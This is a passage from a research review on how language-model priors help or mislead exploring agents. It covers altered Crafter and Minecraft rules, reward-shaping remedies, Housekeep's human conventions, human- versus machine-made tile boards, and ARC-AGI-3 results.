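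Austin and colleagues suggest that models respond to rewards according to the scale usual in text, where a negative number means something has gone wrong. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch once the reward dropped below zero. The minus sign acts as a language cue, which happened to counteract the misleading labels.

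Warnings in the prompt helped less reliably. One version warned that action names might be misleading, and another added an instruction to explore. For Qwen in the bandit setting, regret with misleading rank labels fell from 0.79 to 0.47 with the warning alone and to 0.25 with the added instruction. On the farm, the warning alone raised Qwen's regret with misleading world-knowledge labels from 0.28 to 0.45. For Gemini in the clothing shop, the warning alone lowered regret from 0.56 to 0.18, but with the added instruction regret was 0.25.

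Both additions usually made results worse when the labels were helpful. An instruction to explore also reveals much of the solution when there are only three options. It would be less useful in ELLM's version of Crafter, where exploring could mean trying each of 260 actions in every situation, the kind of search that language was supposed to avoid.

The models in this study have fixed weights and can adapt only by reading the record of earlier choices in the prompt. The results show how strongly a language model can hold to a prior over ten choices, but not how long an agent trained by reward would take to recover from the same bad advice.

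### Familiar objects, unfamiliar rules

A bandit problem has no objects or causes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, carried the idea into Crafter by keeping its familiar objects and changing how they behave. They altered three kinds of rule:

- Terrain: trees may grow near sand, and lava may be safe to walk on.
- Survival: cows may attack the player, and eating a zombie may restore health.
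- Task dependencies: mining stone may yield diamonds, and making a table may take two diamonds instead of wood.

A program checked that the player could still unlock every achievement. The researchers then tested GPT-4 in ordinary Crafter and seven altered worlds. With a method called ReAct, the model reasoned before each action and could refer only to its recent experience. A second method, Induction from Reflection, also gave it five episodes to write down rules it noticed. DreamerV3, which uses no language, trained separately in each world for a million steps. The table shows average reward, which is 1 point per achievement plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost.

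| What changed | GPT-4, ReAct | GPT-4, written rules | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 1.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

DreamerV3 has no common sense that could mislead it, so its results help show whether the altered worlds are harder in themselves. It also did worse in every altered world, so false beliefs can't explain all of GPT-4's losses. When only the terrain changed, GPT-4 with ReAct lost a smaller share of its reward than DreamerV3 did.

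The contrast is clearest in the world with new survival rules and new task dependencies, where DreamerV3's reward fell by 17% and GPT-4's reward with ReAct fell by 81%. On the Crafter score, which favours rare achievements, DreamerV3 rose slightly from 14.2% in the ordinary game to 15.9%, while GPT-4 dropped from 8.0% to 1.3%. The changes apparently didn't make the game much harder to learn from scratch, but they made it much harder for a player who expected ordinary Crafter.

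GPT-4 may have done badly because its knowledge misled it or because that knowledge was no longer useful. A player with no relevant knowledge would also do badly with so little practice, whereas DreamerV3 had a million steps of practice. Testing neutral names in the same altered world would help separate these explanations, but Tang and colleagues did not do this.

When Tang and colleagues stated the true rules in the prompt, GPT-4's reward with ReAct rose from 1.5 to 4.9 in this world, compared with 7.9 in ordinary Crafter when the prompt also stated the rules. Missing information therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap. They attribute the rest to difficulty in understanding and applying rules that contradict common sense.

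Some altered rules were easy to discover by accident. In the world where only task dependencies changed, the player could collect diamonds by hand, and another GPT-4 agent did so more often than in ordinary Crafter. But it made tables less often, because that required a second step, using two diamonds instead of the usual wood. This agent stored only its successful plans, so it had no record of which familiar recipes failed. Its reward in this world was 1.5, compared with 5.0 for ReAct.

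Writing down rules usually helped, but GPT-4 found only about 28% of the true ones. It found terrain rules most easily and task dependencies least easily, which matches the rewards in the table.

### Correcting wrong recipes

*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) returned to these worlds, running Mars with GPT-5.6 Luna and splitting the work between the language model and a checking program. The model proposes rules and actions. The program compares them with what the agent has observed, blocks actions that violate a known condition, and returns the reasons to the model. Across the seven altered worlds, the agent scored about 50% higher on average than the best alternative, though combined rule changes remained difficult. The main comparison used the model with its reasoning turned off, so it probably understates what current models can do.

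Checking can also be too strict. A competing method in the same study learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its planning, and its agent often just waited.

Experiments in Minecraft with altered recipes have produced similar results. *ADAM* (2024) describes an agent that works out which items and actions cause which results. It kept its performance when the recipes changed, while agents that relied on prior knowledge explored inefficiently. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that ADAM had help, including items supplied in advance and a prepared order of lessons.

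Their own agent, XENON, starts with a language model's guesses about what each item requires, but doesn't rely on the model to correct them. In their examples, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated the same errors even after the researchers told it that its plan had failed. XENON corrects the guesses by counting:

1. For each item, the program records how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded and failed.
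2. If an action's failures exceed its successes by a set margin, the program removes it from the choices it offers the language model.
3. If all three actions have failed in this way, the program concludes that the list of required materials is wrong.
4. It replaces the list with materials used for similar items that the agent has already obtained, and tries all three actions again.

The researchers report that this made XENON unusually robust to altered rules. Step 4 still depends on naming conventions, though, because the program judges how similar items are by comparing their names. If "iron sword" and "iron pickaxe" need unrelated materials, a success with one will lead the program to guess the wrong recipe for the other. After too many failed revisions, the program falls back on a list of every material it has seen the agent use.

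### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers have more options when reward trains the agent, because they can control how advice enters the reward. One option is potential-based shaping, the type of bonus that STO-RL used. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is high where the advice considers the agent close to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

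where γ is the discount factor. Over two steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels, as does the potential of every intermediate state on a longer route. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is always −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this total, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

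Suppose a language model wrongly predicts that a rock opens the door, and the designer sets the shaping potential Φ to 1 while the agent holds the rock and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 for picking up the rock, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for carrying it one step, and −1 for dropping it on the next. Discounted to the moment of pickup, these rewards total 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. With an ordinary bonus of 1 for each pickup, the agent could earn more by picking up and dropping the rock for the whole episode than by finding the key.

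The guarantee doesn't cover how long it takes to learn the best policy. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by exactly Φ(s). An agent whose table of values starts at zero therefore learns as if it had no shaping but had started with a value of Φ(s) for every action in s. The potential acts as a prior. If it is wrong, the agent has to correct it through experience, much like the agent with the Beta(8,2) belief, and a larger potential takes longer to correct. In a task with sparse reward, an agent that keeps heading for the rock may not reach the goal during training.

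Many language-based bonuses don't have this form. ELLM rewards the agent for reaching a suggested goal and never subtracts that reward later. ELLA subtracts its bonuses only when the agent completes the task.

### Advice that fades

Another remedy is to reduce the weight of the bonus during training, so the agent maximises r + λₜ·b, where r is the task reward, b is the bonus for following advice, and λₜ shrinks towards zero. Suppose false advice earns a bonus of 2 and the real solution earns a task reward of 1, and the agent can't have both. Following the advice earns more as long as 2λₜ is greater than 1. If λₜ starts at 1 and halves every 100,000 steps, the real solution becomes the better choice just after step 100,000.

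By then, however, the agent may explore too little for the change in reward to help. A fixed schedule also removes good advice along with bad, so on a hard task the agent may lose correct advice before it has reached the goal. DLLM's novelty term is more flexible because it reduces the reward for a goal as that goal recurs, rather than on a fixed schedule.

### Advice the agent can ignore

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, left the reward unchanged and gave the agent the advice as an extra input. Every five steps, Llama 3 70B received a text map of the room, the task and the agent's last five actions, and suggested the next action. The agent's observation became

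o′ = {o, h, h_avail}

where o is the ordinary observation, h is the suggested action, and h_avail is 1 when there is a new suggestion and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm then worked out from the task reward when the suggestions were worth following.

The researchers checked 30 suggestions by hand, and 73% of them matched the best action. They tested the method on three BabyAI tasks.

| Task | Steps to 50% success, without and with advice | Final success without advice | With advice | With perfect advice |
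|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the only object | 1,080,000 and 120,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 475,000 and 400,000 | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object by location | Neither reached 50% | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The ninefold speedup comes from the easiest task. On the second task, learning was only 1.2 times faster. An agent that starts out neither trusting nor distrusting the advice needs some successes before it can learn to trust it, and it succeeds by chance sooner in a simple room. This may explain why the speedup was largest on the easiest task.

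Part of the gain on the hardest task may come from extra information. The language model had information about which object the agent had to fetch, but neither agent in the main comparison received the written task description. When both agents received it, success was 15.9% without advice and 20.4% with it, a gain of 4.5 percentage points instead of 12.3. The description didn't help the agent without advice, so that agent's network may have been unable to use the text.

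Putting advice in the observation should limit the damage from misleading names, since the agent has no reason to follow suggestions that never lead to reward. If the advice were wrong in a consistent way, the agent could learn to do the opposite. But Jain and Grossmann didn't test deliberately wrong advice. The errors in their experiment were scattered among mostly correct advice, so an agent that followed every suggestion would still have done fairly well.

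## How far do the test environments share human conventions?

How often a familiar name misleads an agent depends on the environment's design. The altered environments are designed to contradict common sense, but the standard ones mostly use rules that people already know. Some of the rules in the standard environments would hold almost anywhere, others hold only in games, and a few would surprise even an experienced player.

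| Environment | What a reader of ordinary text could guess | What is arbitrary | How much is online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Cows are food, lakes are for drinking, pickaxes break stone | How much wood a table takes; that a wooden pickaxe can break stone | A paper on the game, and a vast amount about Minecraft |
| Housekeep | Plates go in the kitchen, not the bathroom | Which of several sensible places won the vote | Much about tidy homes in general, little about these votes |
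| NetHack and MiniHack | A minotaur is dangerous | Which wand has which appearance, since this changes with every game | Decades of players' guides |
| MiniGrid and BabyAI | Keys open doors, lava kills | That a key must match the door's colour; that a green square is the goal | Public code and many research papers |

### Crafter's recipes

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, simplified Minecraft's rules for Crafter to make experiments faster. The longest chain of steps leads to a diamond, which the player can collect only with an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player can collect only after making a wooden pickaxe at the table.

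Ordinary knowledge covers part of this chain, since people do smelt iron in furnaces and break rock with pickaxes. But the step of quarrying stone with a wooden pickaxe, which nobody does in real life, comes from Minecraft.

The quantities are harder to guess than the order of the steps. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, includes Crafter with a written briefing. Similar briefings had greatly improved GPT-4's play in earlier work. SmartPlay's briefing omits how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs, so the model has to find these amounts by trial and error.

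An agent without advice has little chance of completing the chain. Hafner let agents explore Crafter for a million steps without task reward. Those using random network distillation scored 2.0%, hardly better than the 1.6% for random actions, while human experts scored 50.5%. The gap leaves a lot of room for language to help, although the experts' lead may reflect practice as well as general knowledge.

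Even Mars, the version of Crafter that contradicts common sense, keeps some human conventions. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) describes Mars as a test that makes stored knowledge unreliable, but Tang and colleagues left the raw materials for tools unchanged because item names usually indicate what an item is made of, so a wooden pickaxe still requires wood. They also balanced the rules so that if one thing reduces the player's health, another restores it. They suggest that a future agent could exploit this by guessing, once it finds that lava is safe, that water might be dangerous. That guess relies on a designer having balanced the rules and would be a poor one about nature.

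### Housekeep's majority vote

The correct answers in Housekeep come from people's judgments, unlike Crafter's rules, which are facts about a program. For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) recruited 372 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them an object and a room. For every surface in the room, such as a shelf or a counter, participants indicated whether the object would be there in a tidy home, in an untidy one, or in neither. Ten people judged each combination of object and room, and a place counted as correct if more than half of them chose it for the tidy home.

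People only partly agreed on where objects belong. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Even after they kept only the eight most consistent of each ten judgements, about 90% of the data showed what they call fair to moderate agreement. People agreed more about where to put tools, stationery and sports equipment than about where to put fruit, medicines and packaged food. A simulated robot with access to all the votes put every object in a correct place, but on average only about 65% of the judges agreed with each placement.

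Kant and colleagues also tested how much of this convention a language model had learned from text. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model, to rank the places in a room for objects from unfamiliar categories, and scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct places come first. With a fill-in-the-blank sentence and no further training, RoBERTa scored 0.42, slightly below the 0.46 for a random order. The score rose to 0.81 after they trained a small network on top of RoBERTa with human judgements about other objects.

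The second result shows that the model's representations of words contained useful information about homes, since the training carried over to new kinds of objects. The first shows that the model did not reliably express this information without training. The outcome probably depends on the model and the form of the question, since ELLM's language model answered yes-or-no questions and accepted at least half of the correct places in each of its four rooms.

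### NetHack's lore and BabyAI's grammar

NetHack dates from 1987, and its players have written detailed guides to it. Hafner notes that even human players need to know a lot about its many items and their effects, and that the researchers who turned it into a test for learning agents trained agents on it for a billion steps. Some of the rules draw on legend. For example, touching a cockatrice with bare hands turns the player to stone, which fits the creature's deadly reputation. Other rules make sense only to someone who has read the guides.

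NetHack also contains something close to a renaming test. An unidentified wand appears only as a description such as "oak wand", and the kind of wand each description refers to changes from game to game. A guide can explain what a wand of death does but not which description it has in the current game, so the player has to experiment. When Mu and colleagues edited such descriptions out of the MiniHack messages, they also removed one of the few things a player can learn only by exploring, not by reading about the game.

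MiniGrid has far fewer rules, and its designers took most of them from everyday life or other games. BabyAI adds instructions that combine a few verbs, such as "go to", "pick up" and "open", with the colours and types of objects in the simulator. The words match the simulator's objects and actions as closely as they did in Jiang and colleagues' table world, and the grammar cannot produce an instruction such as "make the room safer".

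The familiarity of these worlds is a further problem with pretrained models, which often mentioned MiniGrid by name in Six and colleagues' renaming test.

### Boards made by people, boards made by a network

None of these environments has a second version that people had no part in making. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) produced such a pair on a very small scale in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. Each of their worlds is a 4×4 board of red or white tiles, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible boards.

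People made the first set through a chain of guesses:

1. The program starts with a random board and covers one tile.
2. A participant sees the other 15 tiles and guesses the colour of the covered one, on the assumption that a very simple rule generated the board.
3. The program gives the tile that colour, covers another tile and shows the board to a new participant.
4. After all 16 tiles have had a turn, the program records the board and continues.

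The procedure is called Gibbs sampling with people. Each participant's guess moves a board towards what people expect, and lines and simple shapes emerge without any single participant designing the board. The researchers ran 100 chains for 15 rounds each, with 272 participants, and used the 500 most frequent boards.

To make the second set, they trained a small neural network to guess covered tiles on the human-made boards, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. They then repeated the same procedure with the network in place of the participants, again starting from random boards. The two sets had similar statistics. The human-made boards averaged 8.4 red tiles and the machine-made boards averaged 7.4, a difference that was not significant.

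The network produced different boards despite its accuracy, probably because a random board is unlike anything it trained on. Its guesses there depend on its own way of generalizing, and those guesses shape the next board.

### The tile-revealing task

The agent starts with one red tile visible and the other 15 covered. It uncovers one tile at a time and has to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. It earns 1 point for each red tile and 5 for the last one, loses 1 for each white tile, and loses 2 for choosing a tile it has already uncovered. The board changes each episode, so memorising positions doesn't help, and the agent has to learn what boards tend to look like, for example that two red tiles in a row are often part of a line.

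The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it trained for a million episodes on human-made boards only. Kumar and colleagues then tested it on new boards of both kinds. Because some boards are harder than others, they scored each result against a simple rule that picks at random among the covered tiles next to a visible red one:

z = (w − μ) / σ

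Here w is the number of white tiles the agent uncovered, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number for the simple rule over 1,000 attempts at the same board. A lower z is better. For example, if the rule uncovers 4 white tiles on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented numbers), an agent that uncovers 1 gets a z of −2.

People did better on the human-made boards, while the agent did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had never trained on them. The agent had evidently learned something from the human-made boards that differed from what people use.

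### What descriptions changed

The researchers then gave the agent a second job during training. While playing, its network also had to predict a summary of the whole hidden board, which added a term to the loss:

L = L_RL + c · L_task

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_task is the mean squared error between the predicted summary and the correct one, and c is a weight. The agent never received the summary as input and didn't need it after training, as with Lampinen and colleagues' explanations.

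The summary was a list of numbers that came from one of five sources. One source was human descriptions. The researchers asked people to describe each board well enough for someone else to reproduce it, and collected 9 to 12 descriptions per board. Another was coordinate lists, in which a program wrote out the row and column of every red tile. A pretrained sentence encoder turned both kinds of text into numbers. A third source was the colours of all 16 tiles.

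The other two sources used programs instead of sentences. A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw each board by moving a pen around the grid. One version had only basic commands such as "move", "left" and "pen down", while the other could also save recurring sequences as new commands. One of these learned commands drew the shape a participant had called a "U shape". The summaries came from the network that guides DreamCoder's search.

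The table shows which kind of board each agent handled better. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| What the agent also had to predict | Better on | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made boards | < 0.0001 |
| The colours of all the tiles | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Coordinate lists | Machine-made boards | 0.0016 |
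| Human descriptions | Human-made boards | < 0.0001 |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with learned commands | Human-made boards | < 0.0001 |

The agent with human descriptions did better on human-made boards than the original agent (p < 0.0001) and every other agent, but worse than the original on machine-made boards (p = 0.021). The descriptions therefore biased it towards the kind of boards people expect and away from others, rather than simply making it a better learner. The evidence for the harm is weaker than for the benefit, and the p-values don't measure how large either effect was.

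### Human habit or simple structure?

Coordinate lists are also made of words and describe a board completely, but they did not produce the human pattern. Programs with learned commands produced it without any words. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agent benefited from the abstractions in the descriptions. Their other measurements support this conclusion. People's descriptions were shorter on average than coordinate lists, and boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could save new commands.

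A control experiment also ruled out the simpler explanation that any summary from a network familiar with human-made boards would have the same effect. An agent trained to predict the internal representation of an ordinary tile-guessing network improved on both kinds of board and showed no special preference for the human-made ones.

The pretrained sentence encoder casts some doubt on the comparison between descriptions and coordinates. Such encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and may not distinguish well between long lists of rows and columns. Coordinate lists would then be poor summaries for reasons unrelated to abstraction. This problem doesn't affect the results for the programs, which didn't pass through the encoder.

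It is unclear what the agent learned from the descriptions. Lines and U shapes might be human habits, but a preference for simple patterns could also be useful in many worlds that no human designed. The participants were told to assume a very simple rule, so the human-made boards may just be simpler than the machine-made ones. If so, the descriptions taught the agent to expect simplicity, and it did worse on the machine-made boards because they were less simple.

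The experiment can't settle this because all the descriptions and programs were about human-made boards. DreamCoder's learned commands are also abstractions, but of what people had produced. Training an agent on the machine-made boards and people's descriptions of them would show whether human words help with patterns that people didn't choose.

### Is convention match a flaw in the tests?

One view is that shared conventions are a problem because researchers use Crafter and MiniGrid as stand-ins for unfamiliar worlds. If the designer and the writers of the training text share the same expectations, an agent can do well by matching them, and its result will overstate how much language would help somewhere new. In the tile experiment, the same descriptions helped on one set of boards and hurt on another, which shows that this can happen even with a few coloured squares. Tang and colleagues'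 results in altered worlds suggest the same on a larger scale, although some of those worlds were also harder for an agent without language.

Many useful tasks consist largely of human convention. Convention determines where a lunch box belongs, for example. A household robot that ignored what people expect would be useless, however well it modeled gravity, so its knowledge of convention is part of the skill and not a way of cheating the test. In Housekeep, which Kant and colleagues built on this idea, a robot has to infer what people want without instructions.

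Housekeep isolates knowledge of human conventions unusually well. The robot picks up an object by pointing at it from up to 1.5 metres away, and the simulator sets the object down automatically, so the robot needs no skill at grasping or balancing. The task is mostly to find things and know where people would put them.

Whether shared conventions weaken the evidence depends on what the test is for. A gain in Housekeep is good evidence that language helps a robot satisfy people, but poor evidence that it would help an agent explore a place without people. A gain in Crafter is meant to be evidence of help with exploration, so the match between game and text is a problem there.

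The reply also has a limit within the home. If a placement that wins the vote satisfies only about 65% of the judges, a robot that follows the majority will often annoy the family it works for. Tang and colleagues open their paper with a driver who moves from the United States to Britain and must switch to driving on the left. It matters a great deal that drivers keep to one side, but which side depends on the place. An agent needs to know that such rules exist, start with a reasonable guess, and be able to drop that guess quickly.

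### ARC-AGI-3: games without words

A test can also try to leave human conventions out. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that every intelligence test involves prior knowledge, so a fair one should list the knowledge it assumes. The paper introduced the ARC puzzles, which assume only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and exclude language.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which continues this series, released an interactive version in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each environment is a game on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, and players must work out the goal without instructions. The designers allowed objects, geometry, intuitive physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". MiniGrid's DoorKey would break two of these rules because it shows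 a key and marks the goal with a green square.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a strong human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. Ten people tried each environment, and the designers kept only the environments that at least two people solved completely.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI scored 0.26%, according to the launch announcement from ARC Prize (2026). The April revision of the paper lists 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one lets any company's model carry forward notes that it selects.

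This rise shows that models became much better at exploring unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that language priors were the reason. Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and differ in many ways besides what they learned from text. Testing whether language priors were the reason would require comparing two versions of the same agent, one pretrained on language and one not.

Memory alone can greatly change a model's score without adding to what the model knows. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

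Systematic search also worked well on an earlier preview of the benchmark. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that records the situations it has visited and the actions it has tried. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels and clearly beat the language-model agents of the time.

Familiarity with the format is another possible cause. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard number-to-colour code while solving one of the older puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention the code. The foundation keeps the scored games private, but a company could still raise its score by training a model on similar games.

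Language may help Astra in a different way from the priors in the earlier experiments. Its notes included entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", along with a shorthand it invented for each game's rules. Such notes help a model keep track of what it has discovered, even if they contain no expectations about what it will find.

Earlier models did bring expectations to the games, often the wrong ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 recorded games. The models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout or MiniGrid, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. So removing names and pictures of keys doesn't stop a model from applying conventions. The analysis gives examples but doesn't measure how much these mistakes hurt performance. It also relied partly on AI tools, though people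 checked the findings.

The games also follow some video-game conventions. Their levels get harder, the first level teaches the controls, and at least one game gives the player three lives. Anyone who has played video games would expect these features, and a model could have learned them from text about video games.
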